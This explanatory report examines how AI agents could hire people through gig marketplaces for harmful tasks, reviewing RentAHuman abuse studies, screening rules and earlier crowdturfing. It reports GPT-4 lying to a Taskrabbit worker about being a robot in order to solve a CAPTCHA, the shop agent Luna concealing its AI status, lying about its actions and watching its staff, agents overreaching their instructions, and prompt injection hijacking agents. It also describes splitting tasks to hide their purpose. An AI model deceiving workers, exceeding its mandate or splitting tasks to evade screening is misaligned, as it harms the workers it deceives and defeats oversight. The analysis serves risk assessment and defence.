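# How AI agents could commission harmful tasks through gig marketplaces, and which controls would stop them

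## How a gig marketplace works, and what changes when the customer is software

A gig marketplace is a website or app where customers post or buy short jobs and independent workers do them for pay. The jobs range from labelling a photograph for a few cents to assembling a wardrobe or driving someone to the airport. The customer and worker have usually never met. The company that runs the marketplace publishes the job, holds the money and keeps the ratings.

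Until recently the customer was nearly always a person or a firm, but now it can also be an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or payments. The agent can hire a person to do things software cannot, such as carry a parcel or look through a shop window. The hired person takes the place of an actuator, the part of a machine that moves things.

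Many of the orders are harmless, and some are odd. RentAHuman, a marketplace for agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the site, mentions checking whether a shop address exists and watering a tree that looks thirsty. A harmful order would pass through the same steps, and whether anyone would notice it depends on what each party sees at each step.

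### One job, from posting to rating

On Airtasker, an Australian errand marketplace that also operates in Britain and the United States, a customer who wants a television mounted on a wall posts a description with a time, a place and a budget. According to Airtasker's *I posted my task, what's next?*, the listing then goes onto a public feed, interested workers make offers, and the customer accepts one. On acceptance, Airtasker charges the customer's card for the offer plus a connection fee and holds the money in escrow until the customer approves the work. Private messages open only after the customer has picked a worker, according to Airtasker's *What are some safety tips I should follow after posting a task*. Before that, anyone on the site can read what the customer has written.

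Taskrabbit, a competitor, hides more of the customer's details from workers. They never receive the customer's phone number or email address, and they see the full street address only after accepting the task, according to its *Do Taskers See My Phone Number, Email, or Address?*. When the task is done, the worker sends an invoice and Taskrabbit charges the customer's card within 24 hours. Customers cannot pay with cash, outside payment apps or prepaid cards, according to Taskrabbit's *How Do I Pay My Tasker?*.

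Proof that a job was done is often informal, because the customer can inspect the work in person. A customer who is elsewhere needs other evidence. Taskrabbit's *Invoicing Policy* requires photographs of finished IKEA furniture. On Upwork, a site for freelance projects, the customer has 14 days to respond after the worker submits the work. If the customer does nothing, Upwork releases the money automatically, then holds it for five more days to guard against fraud (*How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*). An AI agent can never inspect the work in person, so it depends entirely on files. On RentAHuman, a photograph or location data triggers the payout, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

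Escrow protects workers only once the customer accepts their application. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, and one of them tried a job that paid workers to follow an Instagram page. The researcher applied, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the customer neither accepted the application nor paid. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of widespread exploitation, but they tried only one job, and customers also close listings they have lost interest in. The trial does show that a customer can get a task done before owing anything.

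After an Airtasker job, the customer and worker have 14 days to review each other, and the reviews appear once both are submitted or the time runs out (*My task is done. How do I leave a review?*). Airtasker's *What is the difference between star rating and completion rate* lists the accuracy of the job description among the things workers consider when they rate a customer. On Taskrabbit, a worker who gives a customer a thumbs-down will never be matched with them again. These systems will catch a customer who misdescribed the work, such as the size of a sofa to be moved, but they do much less about a customer who lied about its purpose, because a worker who never discovers that lie has no reason to lower the rating.

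The customer, the worker and the platform each know different things about a job. The customer knows what it was for. The worker has seen one listing, a display name, a rating and perhaps an address. The platform has the most information, including every other listing from the same account and the payment details behind it. Airtasker (2023) told the Australian Treasury that it could give the tax office names, emails, addresses, mobile numbers and earnings from completed tasks. But the platform doesn't know the job's purpose unless the customer writes it down.

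### Kinds of marketplace, and the end of Mechanical Turk

Microtask sites sell small pieces of screen work, such as captioning an image or answering a survey. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* traces it to an internal Amazon system for distributing work that was easy for people but hard to automate. Amazon opened it to outside customers in 2005. Jeff Bezos called it "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Amazon advertised it as "Human intelligence through an API". An API lets a program use a service without a person operating a web page, so a customer's program could post thousands of jobs, collect the answers and approve the payments without anyone on the customer's side reading them.

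Software has been ordering work from people for two decades. On Mechanical Turk, though, a programmer normally decided what to ask for and wrote the instructions, and the program filled in the details of each task. An agent can decide what to ask for and write the instructions itself.

In the *Participation Agreement* for Mechanical Turk, an early gig marketplace, Amazon called the site a "venue" and disclaimed control over the "quality, safety, or legality of Tasks" and any responsibility for screening customers or workers. Workers, but not customers, had to promise not to let scripts or robots do their thinking.

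Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The site had stopped taking new customers on 30 July, and news of the decision to close it came in late August. Existing customers had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which any work they had not reviewed counted as approved. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Research on Mechanical Turk now describes a closed marketplace, but by the time it closed, a program had plenty of other ways to hire someone.

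Freelance sites such as Upwork handle longer projects, which workers mostly deliver as files. Local errand apps such as Airtasker and Taskrabbit send a person to an address. Delivery and ride apps do too, but an order consists only of an item or a passenger, a pick-up point and a destination, and software assigns the driver. The customer writes almost nothing, so there is hardly any text to screen for a harmful purpose.

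RentAHuman belongs to a newer kind of marketplace, built for agents. By its own count, it had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by the summer, but registrations are a poor measure of how many people would turn up for a job. Human Pages, another such marketplace, lets agents search for workers by skill, location and equipment, send them messages and job offers, and pay them, by default in a cryptocurrency.

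### Three ways for an agent to place an order

An agent can fill in the marketplace's web form in a browser, as a person would. It can also send its order through an API, using a key issued by the platform, or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and services. With MCP, the platform publishes a list of actions (search for workers, post a job, hire) that any compatible model can read and use, so nobody has to write a program for that particular marketplace. RentAHuman lets an agent either register its own account during set-up or link itself to a human operator with a pairing code.

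MCP has already reached mainstream errand apps. *Airtasker launches ChatGPT booking for local services* (Tarre, 2026), dated August 2026, reports that Airtasker has connected its marketplace to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Once the customer has signed in, ChatGPT can post the job, compare the offers and assign a worker. Airtasker handles the payment itself, and the customer has to return to its site to top up a wallet, cancel or settle a dispute. In April, Checkatrade (2026), a British site for tradespeople, had announced fixed-price booking for simple jobs inside ChatGPT.

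Taskrabbit has been more cautious. Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance* lists three functions for Taskrabbit's connector to the Claude model: checking availability, listing services and producing a booking link. A person still has to follow the link. The delivery app DoorDash and the ride app Uber seem to have set the same limit, at least at first. Trend Hunter's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Integrations Orchestrate Tasks Across Everyday Apps* (2026), a thin summary written with AI assistance, reports that both kept control of the checkout when they joined ChatGPT.

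For safety, the choice between API and MCP probably matters less than how late in the process a person still has to act. With a booking link, a person makes the purchase. On Airtasker, a person signs in but may not visit the site again before a stranger has the job, though ChatGPT may ask for its own confirmation. An agent with its own account and funds may not need a person to do anything for a given order.

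A worker can rarely tell from the listing whether the customer is software. Of the 303 RentAHuman listings, 204 came through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar could separate them because the platform's server puts a different prefix on the account identifier for each route. The field meant to describe the customer read "human" for 300 of the 303, including every listing that came through the API or MCP. Customers could also change their display names, and one MCP account posted under three. The signs of automation were in the pattern across listings. That same account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which a worker reading one of them would be unlikely to notice. On Airtasker, ChatGPT acts through the customer's existing account, and the company's launch announcement doesn't mention a label for jobs posted this way.

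An accurate label showing how each listing was posted would be of limited help in identifying AI customers, because a person can use an API key and an agent can operate a browser. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly call their 32.7 percent a lower bound on automated posting, but it is not a lower bound on AI customers, since some of those 99 listings may have come from people running simple scripts.

### Where the harmful intent comes from

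If a harmful order does reach a marketplace through an agent, the harm may have started in quite different places.

The simplest case is misuse, where a person wants something harmful done and tells the agent to arrange it. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using RentAHuman's automated channels for abuse.

An agent can also overreach, going beyond its instructions to get something legitimate that its owner wanted. JURIST points out that an agent with a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that its owner never wrote or reviewed. The evidence of overreach is only suggestive. One account, named after the coding assistant Cursor, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the developer knowing. The jobs look harmless, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person posted them.

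An agent can be hijacked even when its owner and its instructions are not at fault. An attacker plants text in a web page or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. On a marketplace, the attacker can also plant text in workers' profiles and the results they send back, because the agent reads those too. Mehta and Deshkumar found no such case among the 303 listings and class it as theoretical for this kind of marketplace.

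A control that works against misuse can fail against overreach and hijacking. Identity verification, which checks that an account belongs to a real, named person or firm, may well lead to the culprit in a case of misuse. After overreach or a hijacking, it leads to someone who meant no harm and may not know that the order exists. Misuse and overreach will also be hard to tell apart in practice, since a person can name a goal and deliberately avoid asking how the agent will reach it.

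### What the worker knows

Workers differ just as much in what they know about the task. Some know everything that matters, such as a person who agrees to sit job interviews under somebody else's name. Others have reason to be suspicious even if nobody has explained the scheme, such as a person paid to open accounts in bulk with a password supplied by the customer. Still others are unknowing workers, who do not know the facts that make the task harmful.

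Task splitting means deliberately dividing a plan into jobs that each look harmless, so that workers don't know what they are helping to do. JURIST describes how an agent could divide the surveillance of one person into small observations by separate workers, none of whom would see the whole. The purpose of a single job can be just as unclear. A worker asked to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours cannot tell from the call whether the answer will be used to correct a map or for some other plan.

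Errand apps also withhold the address and private messages until a worker accepts the job. A detail that should worry the worker may therefore appear after they have committed, and after any check on the public listing.

Whether the worker knows the task is harmful doesn't depend on where the harmful intent comes from. If a hijacked agent hires an unknowing worker, the only person in the chain who intends harm is whoever wrote the planted text, and that person has no account on the marketplace and has paid nobody.

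### What earlier campaigns can and cannot tell

Most of the evidence on paid harm comes from cases organised by humans, including crowdturfing, in which crowds of paid workers manipulate websites. This evidence applies fairly well to software customers because the worker's side of the transaction barely changes. The worker sees the same listing and fee, and lacks the same context. If workers failed to detect a human customer's harmful purpose, there is little reason to think they would detect it when software posts as a human.

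How much is new on the customer's side is debatable. Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman with services that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep bots out), underground sellers of accounts, anonymous drug markets such as Silk Road, and freelance sites. They ask whether each is built around an API, is open on the ordinary web, has escrow, can reach the physical world and accepts arbitrary tasks. Only RentAHuman fully meets all five criteria. But freelance sites fall short only on the API and physical reach, and the comparison leaves out local errand apps. One of these, Airtasker, now meets nearly all the criteria through its ChatGPT connection. Most of these features already existed, and agents have made them easier to use together.

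The older cases are most misleading about the effort involved. A human organiser has to write the jobs, answer questions and chase people who do not turn up. The JURIST article predicts that an agent will produce hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. That is easy to believe, but getting strangers to do the tasks is harder. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled fewer than 3 percent of them. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent totals for the places filled, but both are below that level.

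Human organisers also generally knew what they were organising, and they could lose their nerve or confess. Overreach and hijacking have no close match in that record, so it is little help in predicting how often they will happen or how they will look from outside. The record is also skewed, because much of it comes from court files and investigations, which omit campaigns that nobody detected.

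## AI agents that have hired people, and the abuse measured so far

### The Taskrabbit test of 2023

The first well-known case of an AI model getting a stranger to do a job for it was a safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. In one exercise, the model got a Taskrabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA it could not solve itself. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card (2023), the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot". It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

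The model wrote the messages and the lie, but people did much of the rest. The model could not browse the web in this test, so a researcher operated Taskrabbit for it. Later in 2023, after reading ARC's longer account, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the researcher had also suggested using Taskrabbit. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at gathering resources and copying themselves on their own.

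The test is long out of date as evidence of what agents can do, but it holds up better as evidence of how workers respond. The worker in the test suspected the truth, asked about it, accepted a false answer and finished the job.

### Luna, an agent that hired shop staff

By 2026 an agent could do the hiring with far less help. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna got $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a muralist, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also advertised for staff on the job board Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some a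 job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna hired two full-time workers, and another Andon Labs agent recruited a barista for a café in much the same way, according to Fortune (2026).

Applicants did not always know that they were dealing with software. Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it might put off good candidates. According to Andon Labs, as quoted by Good Morning America, Luna did disclose it when asked directly. This was an improvement on GPT-4's behavior in 2023, but applicants still had to think to ask.

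Luna was a poor organiser. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Two visitors in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the human employee to take payment. Luna also wrote an attendance policy but did not apply it to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

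The Next Web concludes that every important decision followed a human prompt. That fits the dismissal better than the hiring, where the only prompt seems to have been the original instruction to open a shop. Given that broad goal, the agent worked out that it needed people and found them. An agent that overreaches in hiring will probably start the same way.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Luna's conduct as actual harm because Luna lied about its actions and watched its workers. The people affected were those Luna dealt with as an employer, and there is no sign that it hired anyone to harm an outsider. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and says it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, while a person who takes a one-off job from an agent on a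 gig marketplace has, at best, the platform's support desk.

### RentAHuman from February to December

RentAHuman removes the job board and the human employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper mainly about who would be criminally responsible when an agent organises a crime, wrongly states that Matt Schlicht created the site in 2025 as an offshoot of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani as cofounders and dates the launch to early February 2026.

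The press account is much better supported. Y Combinator, the startup programme that took the company on, lists it as founded in 2026. The earliest listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's data dates from 5 February, and Liteplo was still answering reporters' questions as the founder in October. Krook cites the site itself for the 2025 date. The mix-up is understandable because the hidden search keywords on RentAHuman's homepage still include "MoltBot" and "ClawdBot", names from the same wave of agent software.

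On 3 December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, barely more than it had claimed by the summer. Growth has almost stopped, unless many people are leaving as others join. The homepage doesn't show how many jobs have been completed.

It also gives more space to human customers than the site's reputation would suggest. It offers people to hold signs on busy corners, compare designs, do user tests and collect data, and presents letting an agent choose the worker as one option. Y Combinator's profile lists a team of three and mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies, as well as an AI-managed laundromat. In *Hire a human*, an El País article, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that Liteplo said humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

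Findings about "marketplaces for AI agents" are, for now, findings about one small company, RentAHuman, because its direct competitors have almost no listings. Searches on 31 May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) returned 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

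### What happened to people who took jobs there

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work on RentAHuman in February for $5 an hour, but no agent made contact. Rogers then applied for a job that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's offices on behalf of an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent ten messages within 24 hours and then an email, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Rogers took a third job and had still earned nothing after two days.

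Most people organising an errand would have given up on Rogers or tried somebody else before sending a tenth message. Sending reminders takes an agent almost no effort, but in this case they did not work and made the reporter more wary.

By October, workers were completing some jobs. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them. Weiler had set the job up as an art project, so the sign's claim about the customer was at best half true. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Pérez Colomé found no reason for the task, in the listing or elsewhere.

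The Porto job was probably a joke, an experiment or somebody's data collection. But a person planning something at a public building might also want a video of it and its entrance, taken by someone with no connection to them. The customer got this video for a small fee, without giving an explanation.

### What Mehta and Deshkumar counted as abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar's study of 303 listings from February is the only attempt to count abuse on the site. Two coders separately marked every listing as relevant to security or not. They discussed disagreements and recorded a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the relevant listings into six classes.

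| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Identity proxy (posing as somebody else) | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Requests for one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 |

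Some of these listings are hard to explain innocently. One customer wanted workers to open email and phone accounts in bulk. Another listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. Mehta and Deshkumar think it was recruiting money mules, people who lend their names to accounts used for moving criminal money. A third was for a native English speaker to sit job interviews and attend daily meetings under another person's profile. At $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, the impersonation would have cost $1,800, which is little compared with a software engineer's salary.

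Many workers applied for these jobs. One of the email-account listings drew 87 applications, the passcode request 79, a listing related to the interview job 72, and the financial accounts listing 35. The median listing on the site drew 29. Applicants may not have read the text closely, and would not necessarily have done the job, but the wording evidently did not deter them from applying. The platform did not intervene either. The bulk-account listings stayed up for their full term, and several of the problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge.

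The median price across all listings on the site, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker after removing two joke offers of about a million dollars each. The abstract gives this figure as the median for the abuse, but most of the abuse was cheaper. Four of the six classes of abuse, which contain 30 of the 35 abusive listings, had medians of $13 or less. A campaign can still cost a lot in total, because a listing with 100 places at $12 each would cost up to $1,200 to fill.

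### Which of the 35 were really abusive

The reconnaissance class is the largest and the least convincing. Seven of its 12 listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar counted them because an automated system placed the orders and collected the answers, and an attacker could use the same arrangement. The listings do show that capability, but they are weak evidence of abuse because a company that keeps a business directory would place the same orders.

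Another listing in the class, from an MCP account called Clawdia, was for delivering a cold soft drink to the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Both coders independently labelled it security-relevant, and the study presents it as an agent specifying a "target" with no apparent human review. Krook quotes what is almost certainly the same listing, with the same city, time and drink. The recipient in Krook's version is the agent's own user, a man called David, who had ordered a Pepsi.

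One listing in this class does look dangerous. The task was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, and it required skill in open-source investigation. Because the class also includes the Pepsi and library listings, its count is a poor measure of danger. Excluding the reconnaissance class lowers the number of abusive listings in the study from 35 (11.6 percent of all listings) to 23 (7.6 percent).

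The coders also agreed less often than the study claims. It reports a kappa of 0.86 for the first round of labelling. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders disagreed on 24 of 303 listings, so they agreed on 92.1 percent. With two possible labels and so few disagreements, chance agreement cannot be much below one half, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.84 and the reported value is impossible. Chance agreement would have been much higher than one half, because both coders must have called most listings harmless. If each coder flagged between 35 and 51 listings, kappa would be about 0.6 to 0.7. That is still respectable for judgements of this kind, but it leaves more doubt about individual listings.

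Other numbers in the study conflict too:

- The text gives 50,953 applications in total. The table by channel gives 29,953, which is the correct sum of its rows and fits the conversion rates beside it. The last three digits match, so the larger figure looks like a slip.
- The text describes 295 of the 303 listings as filled or partly filled, although 168 were still open. The 295 appears to be the number of places filled, which would be 2.4 percent of the 12,049 on offer. The table gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent.
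- Fourteen jobs that required a worker on site become 8.3 percent of the listings. Fourteen out of 303 is 4.6 percent.

The abusive listings are still there despite these slips, but the counts should be checked before they go into a risk estimate. The platform's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties" on the day of the study, exactly the number of places in the 303 listings. The site was probably counting every vacant place as a job, which would have made it look about 40 times busier than it was. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest instead that the homepage figure covers the site's whole history, but then an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence.

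### Did agents post them?

Mehta and Deshkumar examined the 99 listings that came through the API or MCP and found three kinds of signs that software was at work.

The first is speed. Of the API and MCP listings, 41.8 percent followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7 percent of those from the web page. The study also found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles, some from single MCP or API accounts. Thirteen of the API and MCP listings contained web addresses, a few of which were for sending results straight back to a program.

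Fast posting and repeated titles are good signs of automation, but they don't show whether a person or an agent chose the jobs. A person can ask a chatbot to post 20 variations on a job and watch it do so, which would leave the same signs.

Some of the addresses for returning results belonged to a public tunnelling service, which could have delivered a worker's answers to a program. Others were 127.0.0.1, which always points back to the device using it, so a worker who followed it would have reached only their own phone or laptop. Mehta and Deshkumar cite this address as evidence of a closed loop that ran without people, but this part of the loop cannot have worked. The address looks like a developer's test configuration that got into a live listing. Nobody seems to have been checking what the software posted, which supports their view that the system ran without oversight, but not their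 view of how capable it was.

A few listings read as though an agent had written them for itself. One MCP account offered $90 for a 3D model of a robot shell, with dimensions and positions for the screws, and explained "I need a body". The listing drew 31 applications. An agent may have come up with this alone, or its owner may have thought it would be funny. We can't tell which from the listing.

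The share of listings posted through the API and MCP also fell quickly. More than half of the 303 went up in the first five days, when developers were experimenting with something new. From 10 February onwards, the share was 24.3 percent.

### The seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple filters could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules using keyword searches and numerical thresholds, and ran them on the same 303 listings. The rule for listings with many places at a low price flagged 35, and the one for contact or payment outside the platform flagged 18. The other rules flagged eight listings for account creation, five for paid following on social media, four for shared passwords, two for secrecy or impersonation and one for one-time passcodes. Many listings matched several rules. In total, the rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers counted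 51 as abusive and one as a false positive.

The figure of 51 does not fit the rest of the study. The coders were supposed to put every listing they judged relevant to security into one of the six classes, but the classes add up to 35. Two listings were counted in two classes each, so there may be only 33 distinct listings. At least 16 of the listings that the rules correctly flagged are therefore missing from the six classes of abuse.

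The rule about price and volume, which had 34 successes, is the most likely source of the extra successes. Only 18 of the classified listings belong to classes in which any customer asked for more than ten workers: account fraud, social media manipulation and referral fraud. Unless the threshold for "many" was ten or lower, at least 16 of the rule's successes, the same number as the gap, must have come from outside the six classes.

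The accuracy of the rules depends on what those listings were. If they were abusive, the six classes leave out about a third of the abuse. If they were ordinary low-paid jobs for many people, such as surveys, the rules wrongly flagged between 17 and 19 harmless listings, and the false positive rate would be 6 or 7 percent of the harmless listings instead of about 0.4 percent. The study also did not count obvious spam and test posts as false positives, which makes the rules look slightly more accurate.

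Every listing that Mehta and Deshkumar labelled abusive matched at least one of their rules, but the test was easy. They wrote the rules after reading all 303 listings and finishing the labels, so they already knew which listings they wanted to catch. They argue that this order prevented circularity. It kept the rules from influencing the original labels, but the labels could still influence the rules. Two borderline listings were also added to the abusive group after the rules had flagged them. The false negative rate of zero is therefore very weak evidence of how well the rules would catch abuse in new listings.

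No rule targets reconnaissance, either. The study reports that every abusive listing matched at least one rule, so the 12 reconnaissance listings must have matched rules written for other kinds of abuse, perhaps the one about outside contact. That rule may have caught the request to track down a named person in San Francisco because the listing said how to get in touch, a detail the customer could have left out. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful customer could evade the rules, which they call a minimum baseline.

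YeckehZaare's study gives some idea of how well such rules work on listings from the same site when they have not been fitted to the answers. It compared handwritten keyword rules with human readers' judgements of what proof customers demand from workers. The rules found only 10.4 percent of the listings in which a worker had to prove their identity. They also marked 210 listings as requiring a public post, and the readers rejected 110 of those. Demands for proof are not the same as abuse, and YeckehZaare did not design the rules as a safety filter. But customers describe what they want in too many ways for a list of keywords to identify their requests reliably.

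In February, after the launch week, customers posted about 10 to 15 listings a day on RentAHuman. One person could have read them all quickly, so the site hardly needed automatic filters.

### Later measurements, and the search for a confirmed case

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, accepts that the February study found automated use and real kinds of abuse, but calls for replication on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises about how common they are. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The closest thing to a follow-up is YeckehZaare's snapshot from the end of May, which did not count abuse.

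YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that were not really jobs, which left 779 listings in May. Of these, 676 were labeled "human", 72 (about 9 percent) had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labeled "other". In February, a third of the listings had come through the API or MCP, but none had an agent label. The two shares measure different things, since a label reflects only what the user or the platform entered.

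Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent asked for action in the physical world, compared with 44.7 percent of the others. One would expect this if agents hire people to do what software cannot. However, the labeled listings came from only 20 display names, and many were research fieldwork, so a few busy customers could account for the difference. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data.

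The listings in the study also point to a risk to workers. Of these listings, 30.9 percent asked for something that identified the worker, and 24.4 percent involved signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account. Many of these requests were probably legitimate, but they are common enough that a customer who wants to collect names, faces or working accounts would not stand out.

How much of the work gets finished is unknown. YeckehZaare found that customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings by the time of the snapshot, but couldn't tell why, or whether workers had already done any of those jobs. The platform has the figures that would show this, but it has published only the number of profiles.

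Neither the two studies nor the journalists who tried the site report a confirmed case of an agent commissioning a job that harmed somebody. This is limited reassurance, because both studies covered only public listings. Private messages, finished work and anything that happened afterwards were not visible, so a harmful job that went to plan would have looked like any other closed listing. The suspected harm that was visible looks mostly like old-fashioned fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar reproduce examples of bulk account creation and of job interviews under a false name, and both came through the ordinary web page, where a person fills in a form.

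## Paid manipulation of websites and public opinion

Customers ordered bulk accounts and paid follows on RentAHuman, a new site, but people had been buying both from crowds of strangers since before 2010. Several marketplaces left their records open, so researchers could count the orders and see the prices and some of the results.

### How a campaign runs

*Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) describes the trade in detail and calls it crowdturfing. The word combines crowdsourcing with astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. A customer brings money and a goal, such as a better reputation for a new restaurant, to an organiser (a person or firm, which the study calls an "agent"). The organiser splits the goal into small tasks, such as posting a single fake review, and hands them out to workers. The workers post the reviews and send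 back links or screenshots as proof. The organiser then pays for the work the customer accepts.

The organiser would be the easiest person for an AI agent to replace, because the job is to write instructions, answer messages, check proof that tasks were done and send payments. An agent with its own funds could also be the customer. Workers are harder to replace because each one has an account that looks like an ordinary person's.

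On a large open marketplace, though, the website already handles most of the organising. The customer still has to write the tasks and check the proof, which can include thousands of links. An AI agent would mainly save the customer that work.

### Two Chinese marketplaces in 2011

In September 2011, Wang and colleagues downloaded the campaign histories of two Chinese sites. Zhubajie, the country's largest crowdsourcing site, had a crowdturfing section alongside ordinary design and programming work, while Sandaha offered only crowdturfing.

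| | Zhubajie (since November 2006) | Sandaha (since March 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 76,000 | 3,000 |
| Workers | 169,000 | 11,000 |
| Tasks offered | 17.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Submissions | 6.3 million | 1.4 million |
| Submissions accepted | 3.5 million (56%) | 751,000 (55%) |
| Total spending | $3.0 million | $161,000 |

The study reports that customers spent "more than $4 million" on the two sites, but the figures in its table add up to about $3.2 million. Missing data can't easily explain the gap. Records were incomplete for 8 percent of the campaigns on Zhubajie and 12 percent on Sandaha, and scaling up for those brings the total to only about $3.4 million.

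About $2.1 million of the $3.0 million spent on Zhubajie went to campaigns for registering accounts. These made up 39 percent of the site's campaigns and averaged $71 each. Customers mostly wanted the accounts to make new websites and online games look busy. Campaigns for posts in forums, blogs and chat groups were smaller, at $12 to $16 each.

The usual pay was $0.11 per accepted submission. Close to 70 percent of workers earned less than a dollar in total, while the top 5 percent earned 80 percent of the money. These top workers each ran many accounts. On Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, the top 1 percent of workers had at least 100 accounts each, so a customer who ordered 1,000 posts was hiring far fewer than 1,000 people.

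Many tasks also went undone. Accepted work covered about two-thirds of the tasks on Sandaha but only a fifth of those on Zhubajie, where some campaigns waited up to 15 days for a first submission. Customers on RentAHuman did worse, filling fewer than 3 percent of their places.

### The researchers as customers

In October 2011, Wang and colleagues ran nine campaigns of their own on Zhubajie, with a budget of $15 each. They advertised an iPhone dealer, a package holiday in the Maldives and a car company's prize draw, each on Weibo, the chat service QQ and web forums. The businesses were real, and the links ran through a server that counted clicks. The campaigns drew 894 submissions from 224 workers, and six were complete within a few hours.

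For $45 each, the iPhone campaigns brought 491 clicks and the Maldives campaigns 218. That is $0.09 and $0.21 per click (the study attaches these two figures to the wrong campaigns), compared with about $0.01 for ordinary display advertising. The study nevertheless calls this kind of spam "highly effective" and points out that the travel site sold 11 Maldives trips on the day the campaign began. This is weak evidence, because only two people bought them. Crowdturfing makes more sense for a customer who wants to fake public approval than for one who just wants clicks, which are cheaper to buy through advertising.

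A tenth campaign asked for 300 Weibo posts and allowed one per worker account. It drew 191 posts on the first day and 13 more over the next three days. Wang and colleagues conclude that Zhubajie had about 200 active workers for Weibo. Even that may be too high, because the 204 worker accounts came from only 99 internet addresses, and elsewhere in the study they treat such a gap as a sign that one person is running several accounts. Zhubajie had 169,000 registered workers, but there may have been little more than 100 people ready to do this job at the price offered.

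### The claim that 90 percent of tasks were abusive

Papers on crowdturfing often repeat the claim that it makes up about 90 percent of all tasks on crowdsourcing sites. In *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, Lee, Webb and Ge (2014) credit the figure to Wang's study, but only 121 of the 1,550 listings they sampled from the marketplace Fiverr were crowdturfing.

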